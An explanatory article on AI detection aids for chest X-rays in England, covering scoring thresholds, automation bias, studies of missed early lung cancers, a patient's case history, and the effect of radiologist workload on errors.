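# AI assistance in radiology and missed early lung cancer: how radiologists use detection aids under pressure, and when they defer to them wrongly

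## How is a chest X-ray read, and what does an AI aid add?

A chest X-ray, also called a chest radiograph, is a flat image in which the ribs, heart, blood vessels and lungs overlap. In the UK it is the usual first test for people whose symptoms might mean lung cancer. An early lung cancer can appear on it as a nodule, a rounded spot in the lung up to 3 cm across, though most nodules are benign. Human readers miss some of these cancers, and many hospitals now give them an AI aid, which is software that marks suspicious areas on the image or labels the image normal. The software also makes mistakes, so how much it helps depends partly on how a radiologist responds to a wrong answer, which is harder to measure than the software's accuracy.

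Lung cancer kills more people in England than any other cancer, and late diagnosis is a large part of the reason. The National Health Service (NHS) England guide *Best practice timed diagnostic pathways* puts five-year survival at 21% for 2016 to 2020. Of the lung cancers with a recorded stage in 2020, only 29% were at stage 1 or 2.

### From the GP's request to the CT scan

English hospitals take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year, and GPs request about 2.2 million of them. These figures come from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of the large LungIMPACT trial. An unexplained cough, breathlessness, chest pain or weight loss in a patient over 40 is enough for an urgent request, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Imaging for urgent GP referrals* sets a standard of an X-ray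 within two weeks.

A hospital radiographer takes the image, which goes into a digital archive and joins the worklist, the queue of images that still need a report. A radiologist, or a radiographer with extra training, reads the image alongside the GP's short note and, ideally, the patient's older X-rays, then writes a report for the GP. Examining the image takes 20 to 30 seconds on average, according to *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays*, an investigation by HSSIB, England's patient-safety body. Many hospitals send part of the queue to outside companies whose radiologists work remotely.

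If the report suggests cancer, the patient needs computed tomography (CT), which produces cross-sectional images of the chest, and an urgent appointment with a specialist. NHS England wants the X-ray report at once or within 24 hours, the CT scan on the same day or within 72 hours, and an answer for the patient by day 28. Its guide also allows a CT scan after a normal X-ray if the symptoms remain worrying. Waits are longer in practice. In April 2025 the median was 2 days for the report on an X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT, though the CT figure includes both urgent and routine scans.

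HSSIB investigators followed the X-rays of one patient, Tracey, who was 49 and had never smoked. Her GP requested a chest X-ray on 10 May 2019 for a cough that had lasted five months, and the hospital took it the same day. A consultant radiologist reported it on 24 May. The lungs looked clear apart from a minor change at the left base, but the right edge of the heart was hard to make out, so the radiologist suggested another X-ray from the side. A radiologist at an outside company reported that one in June and found nothing. A third X-ray, from an emergency department in January 2020, also led to no finding. A CT scan on 2 February 2020 showed a probable tumour of about 4 cm in the lower left lung and small nodules throughout both lungs.

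The hospital's lead radiologist, who by then knew the diagnosis, looked again at the chest X-ray from May 2019 and saw a mass behind the shadow of the heart. An independent reviewer thought many radiologists would have missed it. Tracey's cancer was probably not early even then. A lung specialist judged that it had already spread, in deposits that would have been visible on a CT scan but not on a chest X-ray.

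The difference comes from how the two machines build an image. For a standard chest X-ray, the beam enters through the back and leaves through the front, and the brightness of each point depends on everything the beam passed through. A 1 cm nodule adds a centimetre of soft tissue to a path that may already run through muscle, a rib and the heart, so it changes the grey only slightly, and the edge of a rib or a vessel can hide or resemble it. In CT, the beam circles the patient, and a computer combines measurements from many angles to calculate the density of each point in a thin slice. The rib then appears beside the nodule instead of on top of it. However, CT is scarcer. In the figures HSSIB used, the UK had 8 scanners per million people, compared with a European average of 21.4.

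### Scores and thresholds

Older AI aids, known as computer-aided detection or CAD, searched for features that programmers had specified by hand, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Current products use deep learning. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies, explains that a deep learning model learns the relevant features from examples. A developer collects thousands of X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The model takes each image as a grid of brightness values, passes them through many layers of weighted sums, and outputs one number for each abnormality it covers. Training compares that number with the radiologists' label, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

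The software's weights stay fixed during hospital use. The software also has less information than the person reading the X-ray. Chest X-ray products could not compare a new image with an old one, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new technology.

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) describes how one commercial product displays its findings. The software gives each abnormality a score from 0 to 100%, and it circles the spot and prints the score only if the score is above 15%. Some of its circles enclosed nipples, the edge of a shoulder blade, or blood vessels pointing straight at the detector. Small differences between images also affect what it marks. A 71-year-old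 woman had a second X-ray because the first had cut off the bottom of her lungs. The software marked a suspected nodule only on the second, and a human reader reported both as normal. Ten months later, a CT scan showed a cancer at the root of her right lung.

The score ranks images from less to more suspicious, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be for the aid to mark an image. A threshold of 15% is one choice, and nothing about lungs requires it. Suppose a product scores 10,100 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a lung cancer and 10,000 do not. The table gives invented results for two thresholds.

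| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 95 | 80 |
| Cancers called normal (false negatives of the AI) | 5 | 20 |
| Cancer-free images marked (false positives of the AI) | 2,000 | 500 |
| Cancer-free images called normal | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.94% | 99.79% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with disease that the software marks as abnormal, here 95 out of 100 at the lower threshold and 80 at the higher one. Specificity is the share of cases without disease that it marks as normal, here 8,000 out of 10,000 at the lower threshold and 9,500 at the higher one. Lowering the threshold therefore finds 15 more cancers but flags 1,500 more healthy people, or 100 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other,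 while a better model can reduce both.

Negative predictive value is the share of images the software calls normal that really are free of the disease. At the low threshold it is 8,000 out of 8,005, or about 99.9%, but it is this high mostly because cancer is rare. A program that called all 10,100 images normal would reach 99% and find no cancers. The value also changes with the group of patients. If half of the images showed cancer, as can happen in an experiment, the same software at the same threshold would have a negative predictive value of about 94%.

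Hospitals can also make this trade without changing the score, by choosing which findings count as an alarm. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in Greater Manchester with a product that detects 124 findings. The team ran it on 1,282 X-rays from people with confirmed lung cancer and on 13,802 ordinary X-rays from GPs' patients, with the output hidden from staff. When 18 findings counted, sensitivity was 90.8% and specificity 90.0%. With 41 findings, sensitivity rose to 97.3% but specificity fell to 62.7%, and the software would have flagged 38% of all the GPs' X-rays. The team chose 32 findings, which gave a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 79.1%. These sensitivities somewhat overstate the software's performance, because the cancer group included only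 X-rays on which the original human report had described an abnormality, which left out cancers that the first reader had overlooked. The specificities are estimates that assume 1% of the GPs' X-rays showed a cancer.

### Four ways to use the output

In second reading, the radiologist judges the plain image first, then switches on the AI output and decides whether to change that judgement. In concurrent reading, the AI's circles, labels and scores are on the screen from the start. Most commercial products have been validated for one of these two uses, according to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*. The guide cites several CT studies in which concurrent reading was faster, which makes it attractive to a department with a backlog. However, with concurrent reading nobody, including the radiologist, knows what he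 or she would have thought of the image without the marks.

Prioritisation software moves suspicious images up the queue, but a human still reads every image. The product in Greater Manchester can do this in the background, so that the reader sees a priority level and no marks. Even then, a reader who knows how the queue works can guess from an image's position whether the software flagged it. LungIMPACT combined prioritisation with concurrent output. In its five hospital trusts, the software returned every X-ray to the archive with marks and labels, so readers always had its output as they read. On randomly chosen days, it also sent a notification to the worklist for each image it flagged as possibly abnormal, so that staff could report those images first.

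The most radical proposal is to let the software report normal images itself, with no radiologist seeing them unless a clinician asks for a review. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that UK law currently forbids this because a human operator must sign off the report. This use also requires a very low threshold for flagging an image as abnormal. They cite studies with sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67%, which means the software could clear only about a quarter to two-thirds of the normal images.

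### Automation bias and dismissal

As long as a human signs the report, a wrong AI output harms a patient only if that person fails to correct it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite one's own contrary evidence. Brady and colleagues expect it to be stronger when radiologists are tired or short-staffed.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the software leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader, relying on the absence of a mark, misses it too. In an error of commission, the software circles a nipple shadow, the reader reports a possible nodule, and a healthy person goes for a CT scan. The same terms are used in mammography (breast X-rays). *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes commission as diagnosing cancer on a normal mammogram. NICE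 advisers were particularly uneasy about omission. They thought a clinician who sees the label "normal" first may already have an idea of the image and notice less in it.

Radiology staff in Glasgow had both worries. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 of them before their hospitals introduced an AI aid and 14 of them again afterwards. One radiologist described X-rays of young patients in which the software had marked the hilum, the root of the lung. Without the AI, this radiologist would have called the X-rays normal and moved on, but instead saved them and asked a colleague for a second look. The mark had plainly made the radiologist doubt an otherwise easy judgement, though asking a colleague to check does not count as automation bias. Another radiologist had found several cancers the software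 had missed, including a significant nodule on an image it had labelled normal.

Harmful deference occurs when a reader who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI output. A cancer that both the software and the reader miss does not prove automation bias, since the reader might have missed it anyway. To show harmful deference, researchers must know what the same reader, or a comparable one, would have reported without the software. Routine work with concurrent reading does not provide that comparison, as Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge about their own trial.

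Readers also err in the opposite direction, by wrongly dismissing AI warnings. Dismissal is right if the software has circled a nipple but wrong if it has circled a tumour. It is also common. PSNet's *Clinically missed cancer* (2015) summarises a mammography study in which radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts. Woznitza and colleagues fear that frequent false alarms will produce a "cry wolf" effect, in which readers stop trusting the marks.

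The invented table shows why both habits are easy to acquire. At the low threshold, 2,000 of the 2,095 marked images contain no cancer. A reader who dismissed every mark would be right about 95% of the time, but would gain nothing from the 95 cancers the software had found. Trusting the "normal" label would seem even more justified, because only about one in 1,600 of those labels is wrong. A radiologist could agree with the label for a very long time before reading an X-ray where it was wrong.

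## How often is early lung cancer missed, and why?

Readers working without AI also miss some lung cancers, and the largest count of these misses comes from Leeds. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) covered all 4,698 patients diagnosed with lung cancer at Leeds Teaching Hospitals between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 2,129 had at least one chest X-ray requested by a GP in the year before diagnosis. The first of these X-rays was reported as negative for 376 patients (17.7%), a sensitivity of 82.3%.

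That figure depends on what counts as negative. The team counted 1,383 reports as positive because the reader suspected cancer or advised urgent investigation, and another 370 because the reader described something less alarming that needed follow-up. The 370 included every report of pneumonia, even if the reader had not asked for another X-ray. The negative reports were 230 that mentioned an abnormality but asked for nothing further, and 146 that described no abnormality. If only suspicion of cancer or a call for urgent investigation counted as positive, sensitivity would fall to 65%. If only an entirely normal report counted as a miss, the miss rate would be 7%.

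Other studies of patients with symptoms give similar results. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), in *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, pooled five studies from general practice and found a sensitivity of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Only one of the five had a low risk of bias, and it included so few cancers that its interval ran from 19% to 99%. The pooled specificity, 68%, is much less certain. The individual studies ranged from 40% to 99%, and two of the lower values came from patients whom GPs had already referred urgently for suspected cancer. Such patients probably have more wrong with their lungs even when they don't have cancer.

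A second Leeds study, which shares a few patients with the first, suggests that specificity is higher in a broader group. Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, followed 8,996 people over 50 who had symptoms and asked for a chest X-ray themselves. Of the 8,882 who did not develop lung cancer within a year, 90.2% had a negative X-ray, which is the specificity. Of the 114 who did, 28 had a negative X-ray, so the sensitivity was 75.4%. Extending the follow-up to two years raised the share of cancers with a negative X-ray from 25% to 37%, but some of the extra tumours may not have existed on the day of the X-ray. The usual one-year window is a compromise between counting too few misses and counting tumours that nobody could have found.

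Older estimates vary even more. *Lung cancers missed on chest radiographs* (2008) reports miss rates of 20% to 90% in clinical practice. Relias Media's *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation* attributes a similar spread to differences in study design, since some researchers counted confirmed cancers and others counted any solitary nodule.

Lung cancer is still unlikely after a negative X-ray. In the second Leeds study, only 28 of the 8,043 people with a negative result, or about one in 290, were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. In *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice*, Bradley, Nicholson and Funston (2021) estimate that a full-time GP sees roughly one new lung cancer a year, and that the X-ray will miss one about every five years. To find that one patient, doctors would have to do further tests on some 330 people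 with negative X-rays.

None of these figures is specific to early cancer. In the first Leeds study, 70% of the patients were at stage 3 or 4 at diagnosis, and large tumours are easier to see. By a rough calculation from the published numbers, the first X-ray was negative for 20% of the patients who turned out to be at stage 1 or 2 and for 17% of the others. But those stages were recorded at diagnosis, often months after the X-ray. Experiments with small nodules give higher miss rates. According to *Lung cancers missed on chest radiographs*, readers may overlook up to 40% of cancers even when they know that the test set contains many. The miss rate for tumours that are still small is therefore probably higher than one in five.

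### Which of these cancers could a reader have seen?

The Leeds researchers classified the reports without looking at the images again, so their 376 negative X-rays may include tumours completely hidden behind other structures, visible tumours that the reader overlooked, and tumours that the reader described but thought harmless. An AI aid that works on the same image can help with the last two groups but can do little about the hidden tumours.

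Separating these groups requires looking at the old X-rays again. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Missed Lung cancers on Chest Radiographs* describes how hospitals can do this as an audit. Staff start from a list of patients with lung cancer, collect every chest X-ray report from the 12 months before diagnosis, and re-examine the images on which the reader did not suspect cancer. The College's target, as HSSIB quotes it, is for readers to identify a lesion in 75% of the X-rays on which one is present.

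*Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?* cites reports that more than half of newly diagnosed patients had abnormalities on earlier images. But anyone who re-examines those images knows that the patient has cancer, and often knows from a CT scan exactly where it is. People tend to underrate how hard a diagnosis was once they know the answer, which is called hindsight bias. A faint grey patch beside the heart looks like a tumour to somebody who has just seen the tumour on CT, but the first reader had to pick it out from all the other faint grey patches on an image that was most likely normal. A lesion described as "visible in retrospect" therefore left a trace on the image, but a competent reader would not necessarily have reported it.

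A fairer test would mix the old X-rays with images from people who stayed healthy and show them to readers who do not know which are which. One CT study did at least include such a comparison group. Health Imaging's *Most interval lung cancers missed at NLST screening* reports that David Gierada and colleagues reviewed scans from 44 people in an American screening trial who developed lung cancer within a year of a negative CT scan, along with scans from participants who did not. They judged that 40 of the 44 cancers (91%) were already present on the earlier scan. That figure does not apply to chest X-rays, because more tumours are hidden on X-rays than on CT.

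Routine hospital records, by contrast, undercount missed findings. Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, searched 135,251 reports at a Japanese hospital for expressions such as "looking back" and "addendum". They found 962 overlooked findings, about 0.7 per 100 examinations. Only two were on plain X-rays, which the hospital's radiologists read only for selected departments. The team considers the overall rate an underestimate because radiologists do not write down every earlier miss and are reluctant to record a colleague's mistake.

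### Search, recognition and decision

A report may omit a visible tumour because the reader never looked at it, looked at it without noticing anything, or noticed it and judged it harmless. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* calls these search errors, recognition errors and decision errors. Harold Kundel and colleagues introduced this classification in 1978 after recording clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. HSSIB attributes about 30% of missed lung cancers to search errors, about 25% to recognition errors and about 45% to decision errors, citing *Missed lung cancer* (2017), a review by del Ciello and colleagues.

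An eye tracker shines infrared light at the reader's eyes and uses the reflections to calculate where they look and for how long. If the reader never looks at the tumour, the miss is a search error. If they look at it for less than about a second, researchers assume that they did not recognise anything, and call the miss a recognition error. A longer look suggests that the reader was considering what the spot might be, which makes the miss a decision error. Researchers have to infer the difference between recognition and decision errors from viewing time, because the tracker does not record what the reader was thinking.

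Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, used eye tracking to find out which kind of error causes the most missed nodules. They asked seven experienced radiologists to report only the nodules in 120 chest X-rays, which contained 81 nodules between 5 and 20 mm across. The radiologists missed 27% of them. The team tracked the eyes of four radiologists on 45 of the images and found that they had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they reported. The team classed 65% of these misses as errors of interpretation because the radiologist had looked at the nodule for more than a second.

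The radiologists made no search errors in this experiment, whereas such errors make up 30% of the usual breakdown. This is probably because they knew they were looking for nodules, could ignore everything else, and had up to a minute per image, two or three times as long as usual. If search errors are excluded from the usual breakdown, the share of recognition errors rises from 25% to 36% and that of decision errors from 45% to 64%, almost exactly what Manning and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, but decision errors are much more common than recognition errors in both sources.

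The missed nodules were, on average, about as conspicuous as the detected ones. Manning and colleagues calculated an index of conspicuity for each nodule from its size, the sharpness of its edge and its contrast with the surroundings. The index explained less than 1% of the variation in the radiologists' scores. The researchers accept that their nodules covered a limited range, and that smaller and fainter ones might have shown a clearer relationship. They attribute the misses to nodules that look so much like normal structures, such as blood vessels, that a reader cannot reliably tell them apart. A sharper image may not help, since it sharpens the ribs and vessels too.

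An AI aid's mark on the image helps differently with each kind of error. After a search error, it draws the reader's attention to a spot they had not looked at. After a decision error, the reader has already examined the spot and dismissed it, so the mark helps only if it changes the reader's mind. Readers who are willing to change their minds can also defer to the software when it is wrong. Manning and colleagues suggested artificial intelligence as one remedy, along with a second human reader and feedback on mistakes. They also found that 80% of correct negative decisions were made within a second, and proposed telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before dismissing a spot, the more likely they are to be wrong.

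### Size, position and expectation

Small tumours are easier to miss, but no size guarantees detection. *Leveraging Deep Learning Decision-Support System in Specialized Oncology Center* notes that nodules of 5 to 6 mm are occasionally visible on a chest X-ray, while experienced radiologists overlook larger lesions. Tumours of any size are harder to find if they have soft edges or low density.

A cancer's position matters at least as much. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists the blind spots of the chest, including the top of the lung, the angle between the heart and the diaphragm, and the area around the roots of the lungs. The collarbone and first ribs cross the top of the lung, and branching vessels near the roots can look like nodules. Several studies found that readers miss more cancers in the upper lobes, but HSSIB points out that more cancers grow there.

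Finding one abnormality can stop a radiologist from finding the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and it contributed to 22% of the diagnostic errors in one study cited by HSSIB. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes the CT of a 60-year-old woman with two separate lung cancers. The radiologists found a nodule at the top of her right lung, stopped looking, and missed the second one in her left lung, just above the arch of the aorta. A related habit is satisfaction of report, in which a radiologist repeats the conclusion of an earlier report, either their own or a colleague's.

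Readers can also overlook something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

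The gorilla experiment, often quoted as evidence that radiologists miss obvious things, is most relevant to X-rays taken for another reason, such as sudden chest pain, when the radiologist isn't looking for a tumour. It is weak evidence about why radiologists miss nodules they are looking for, because the participants' task was to find nodules and the gorilla was unrelated to it. A later study from the same research group, which Orenstein describes in *Radiology Today*, found that even experienced radiologists who are looking for one abnormality can completely miss another.

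According to HSSIB, readers are also more alert to cancer in patients they believe to be at high risk, and they judge that risk partly from age, medical history and other abnormalities on the image. Fatigue and working conditions affect alertness too.

### Tracey's three X-rays

Several of these causes combined in the case of Tracey, the 49-year-old non-smoker whose three chest X-rays raised no suspicion of cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays without AI and in quiet, undisturbed surroundings, so interruptions do not explain the misses.

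The tumour's position behind the heart contributed to the miss, as did the radiologist's expectations. The request for the first X-ray did not mention smoking, so the radiologist assumed that the patient did not smoke and thought cancer unlikely. The radiologist had more than 40 years of experience and asked for a side view instead of a CT scan out of a habit formed before CT was available. The hospital took fewer than ten side views in 2019, and its investigators later concluded that a CT scan would have been the better choice.

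The GP mentioned the unclear heart border in the request for the side view but left out the cough. The request went to a radiologist at an outside company who had not reported a side view for years. Nobody could establish whether this radiologist had opened the earlier X-ray, because the computer system keeps no record of that. By January 2020 the request included chest pain and a year of coughing, but two reassuring reports had made a third more likely. The third radiologist told HSSIB that neither this history nor the earlier reports had rung "alarm bells", and that the shadows of the left breast and the aorta had covered the abnormality.

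The experts who reviewed the images afterwards all knew about the cancer, and they disagreed about how bad the misses were. HSSIB's independent reviewer saw "clearly an abnormality" on the side view and would have expected a radiologist to spot it. The outside company's reviewer called the signs on the same image extremely subtle and thought the diagnosis was mainly possible in retrospect. The hospital said its radiologist should have identified the abnormalities on the January X-ray, but the independent reviewer found that image difficult.

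The negative reports influenced Tracey's GPs. She had 15 consultations in 2019, eight of which included recorded respiratory symptoms. Doctors tested her for asthma, then attributed her breathlessness to stress because her husband had just had a stroke. She came to believe this herself. "I didn't fit the tick box, so I didn't get a CT scan," she told the investigators.

### What does a miss cost?

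In Leeds, the median time from the first X-ray to diagnosis was 43 days after a positive report and 204 days after a negative one. At diagnosis, 33.5% of the patients with a negative X-ray were at stage 1 or 2, compared with 29.0% of those with a positive one, even though the extra five months should have given tumours time to spread. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives 29.8% for the positive group, but that is the share for all patients.

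Splitting the patients by how quickly they were diagnosed makes the reason clearer. The table shows the share of each group at stage 3 or 4, excluding the few patients whose stage was unknown.

| Time from first X-ray to diagnosis | Positive first X-ray | Negative first X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 weeks | 88% of 854 patients | 96% of 26 patients |
| After 6 weeks | 55% of 894 patients | 64% of 350 patients |
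| All patients | 71% of 1,748 patients | 66% of 376 patients |

In the first two rows, late-stage disease is more common after a negative X-ray, but in the bottom row it is less common. This can happen because almost half of the positive group were diagnosed within six weeks, and most of those people had advanced cancer. An advanced tumour is often large enough to show on an X-ray and makes the patient ill enough for doctors to act quickly. These patients raise the share of late-stage disease in the positive group, while the negative group contains hardly any of them.

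The difference in the middle row, 64% against 55%, is statistically significant, but it isn't a fair measure of the harm from a missed cancer either. The X-ray result itself affects how soon the diagnosis comes, so sorting patients by speed of diagnosis removes the most obvious advanced cancers from the positive group and leaves the negative group almost intact. Bradley and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about harm from their data.

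A patient would want to know how the same tumour would have turned out if the reader had found it. Suppose that half of the missed tumours were at an early stage on the day of the X-ray, and that only a third still were at diagnosis. That third would be close to the share in Leeds, yet one in six of these patients would have lost the chance of a diagnosis at an early stage. The Leeds data cannot rule this out, because nobody knows the stage of the missed tumours at the time of the X-ray.

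Survival is just as hard to interpret. Patients with a negative X-ray lived for a median of 412 days after it, and those with a positive one for 328 days. However, the study leaves out patients whose cancer was missed on the X-ray and who died before it was diagnosed.

Research that follows the same tumours over time suggests that missed cancers harm patients. HSSIB cites a 1999 study by Quekel and colleagues in which missing a cancer on a chest X-ray delayed the diagnosis by more than a year, and 43% of the lesions progressed to a later stage in that time. Fewer of these patients had surgery that could cure them. *Interval lung cancer after a negative CT screening examination* (2017) reports that in the American CT screening trial, 84% of the people whose cancer was diagnosed within a year of a negative scan died of it, compared with 35% of those whose cancer the screening found. Part of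 that gap must come from biology, since fast-growing tumours are the most likely to cause symptoms between scans.

The experts in Tracey's case also disagreed on this point. Her hospital concluded that the delay had caused permanent, severe harm, because an earlier diagnosis might have found the cancer at an earlier stage. The lung specialist who thought the cancer had already spread by the first X-ray estimated this from the size of the deposits on the later CT scan and typical growth rates. On that view, the delay probably did not change her stage and had minimal effect on her treatment, though she had symptoms for longer. The specialist added that an investigation nearer the start of her cough might have made a difference.

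So a miss can delay a diagnosis by many months without changing the stage, if the cancer had already spread. But if the patient has a single 1 cm tumour that a surgeon could remove, the same delay might decide whether a cure is possible. Neither Tracey's case nor the average for all Leeds patients shows how often that happens. Small, removable tumours like this are the main reason for trying to find more cancers on chest X-rays.

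Specialists also disagree about how to respond to missed cancers because it is unclear how much harm a miss does. Some of those HSSIB interviewed wanted low-dose CT, which uses less radiation than an ordinary CT scan, to replace the chest X-ray as the first test. Others pointed to the shortage of scanners, the many harmless nodules that CT would find, and the radiation, which equals about six months of natural background exposure, compared with ten days for a chest X-ray. Written warnings do not seem to be enough. In a study of 1,488 patients, every normal X-ray report recommended a CT scan to exclude cancer, but only 10% of the patients with such a report had the scan.

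HSSIB recommended research into low-dose CT for patients with symptoms, and clearer advice from NICE on what doctors should offer when symptoms persist after a negative X-ray. *Making cancer care safer* (Hislop, 2026) reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Research has since commissioned research to prepare for clinical trials. Tracey's hospital made CT the standard next step after any unclear chest X-ray, without waiting for that research.

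In its remaining recommendation, HSSIB called for national guidance on the independent testing of AI products that detect lung disease. The radiologists it interviewed all welcomed the prospect of such help, but one of them, a research director at Oxford, had seen an algorithm diagnose lung disease with 99% confidence when given a picture of a cat instead of a chest X-ray.

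## Does workload pressure make radiologists miss more?

The UK has too few radiologists for the number of images its hospitals take, and the gap is growing. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had replies from every department, puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, and forecasts 40% by 2030. The College, which represents radiologists and lobbies for more of them, bases the 32% on its own estimate of how many the country needs. The trend does not depend on that estimate, because consultant numbers grew by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while CT, MRI and other complex scans in England grew by 9% in the latest financial year. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, against a European Union average of 12.7.

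Hospitals cover the gap with overtime, temporary staff and outside companies. This cost £362 million in 2025, of which the outside companies received £241 million. Heads of department estimate that their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours. Some of the outsourced work comes back to the department, and 90% of heads worry about extra tasks such as double-checking the companies' reports. Even so, more than a million examinations in 2024/25 missed the target of a report within 28 days. AI has not changed workloads much so far. Among departments that use it to interpret images, 13% say it has reduced their workload and 15% say it has increased it.

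GPs' chest X-rays compete with all of this for radiologists' time. One head of department told the College that urgent hospital work often takes up every available radiologist, which delays everything else. About four in five heads of department know of patients whose condition worsened because of such delays.

A department with too few radiologists can let its backlog of unread scans grow, which delays reports, or it can read faster. Only faster reading gives a reason to expect more missed cancers. The census measures the backlog but doesn't count missed cancers.

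### Reading against the clock

The most direct test is to make radiologists hurry and count what they miss. *The tradeoff dilemma*, in Applied Radiology, describes a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues that did this. They first measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at that pace and 12 others, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. In 60 reports at each speed, the radiologists made 6 major misses at their normal pace and 16 at double speed.

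Because the researchers assigned the scans at random, speed is the most likely cause of the difference, which is statistically significant (p = 0.032). But the result comes from five people, one of whom did not get worse. Doubling the speed is also a drastic change. If the UK's radiologists absorbed their entire 32% shortfall by working faster, with no overtime, outsourcing or backlog, they would have to work about one and a half times as fast. The experiment doesn't show whether a smaller increase does proportionally less harm or almost none.

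Two experiments with other images suggest the opposite. Edwards and colleagues had 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and the radiologists reported fewer false positives under pressure. Whitaker and Cox describe that result in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy* and add a small study. They showed 30 X-rays of limbs and pelvises, half of them abnormal, to 21 student radiographers in three groups of seven.

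| Time per image | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| 30 seconds | 78% | 83% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 76% | 73% |

The students with the least time were the most accurate, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the group with the least time and the group with unlimited time runs from 2 points worse to 19 points better. The results therefore suggest only that a large loss of accuracy is unlikely for these students and these images. The slowest student in the unlimited group also had the worst score, which lowered the group's average, and students who finished early may have disturbed the others as they left. Finding a broken wrist is also different from finding a faint nodule behind a rib, so the results may not apply to missed lung cancer.

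Fewer false positives do not necessarily mean better reading. A reader with no time to study doubtful shadows will report fewer of them, whether they are harmless or not. This has the same effect as raising the threshold on an AI aid, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The students' results fit this pattern, with higher specificity and slightly lower sensitivity at 15 seconds than at 30, though the differences could be due to chance.

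Some of the reading time that radiologists lose under pressure may be of little use. In the eye-tracking experiment by Manning and colleagues, radiologists had already looked at every nodule they missed, so more time would probably not have helped them detect many of those nodules. Extra time should matter more for search errors, because a reader who stops early leaves parts of the image unexamined. No result here tests that directly, but it would help to explain why faster reading reduced accuracy so much on CT, where a radiologist has to go through many slices and several organs.

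All of these experiments are also short. Nearly all the radiologists in Edwards's study coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept it up. Radiologists in an understaffed department have to keep up that pace all day for months, so tiredness may do more harm than speed, and a single timed session cannot measure the effect of that tiredness.

### Busy shifts and slow reports

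Hospital records cover whole working days, but they show only correlations. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports on a study of neuroradiologists, who read images of the brain, head and spine. Shifts with a diagnostic error averaged 46.6 examinations, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one.

Part of the gap that the headline attributes to workload would appear even if workload had no effect on accuracy, because radiologists have more chances to make a mistake on a longer list. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 examinations and half have 60, and radiologists get one examination in a thousand wrong however busy they are. Shifts with an error would then average about 50 examinations, and shifts without one about 40. Researchers have to compare errors per examination to find out whether busy radiologists are more error-prone.

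The study also found that shifts with perceptual errors, in which the radiologist failed to notice something, averaged 49.5 examinations, while shifts with errors of interpretation averaged 43.3. Reading more examinations gives more chances for both kinds of error, so it can't by itself explain this difference. Perceptual errors make up 60% to 80% of the total, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, so an effect of workload on them would matter.

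Case mix, meaning which patients and examinations are on which shift, is another possible explanation. About 60% of the errors involved emergency patients or inpatients, and 84% of those errors were perceptual. If the busiest shifts also have the most emergencies, the type of work could produce the pattern even if the amount of work had no effect.

Case mix can also hide a real effect of reading speed on errors. Difficult images take longer to read and cause more errors, so slow reading looks riskier than it is. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* covers a study that compared reports containing errors with control reports. The 30 X-ray reports with errors took 1.2 minutes on average, and the controls took 1.0. The 27 CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes, and the controls took 25.0. Neither difference was significant.

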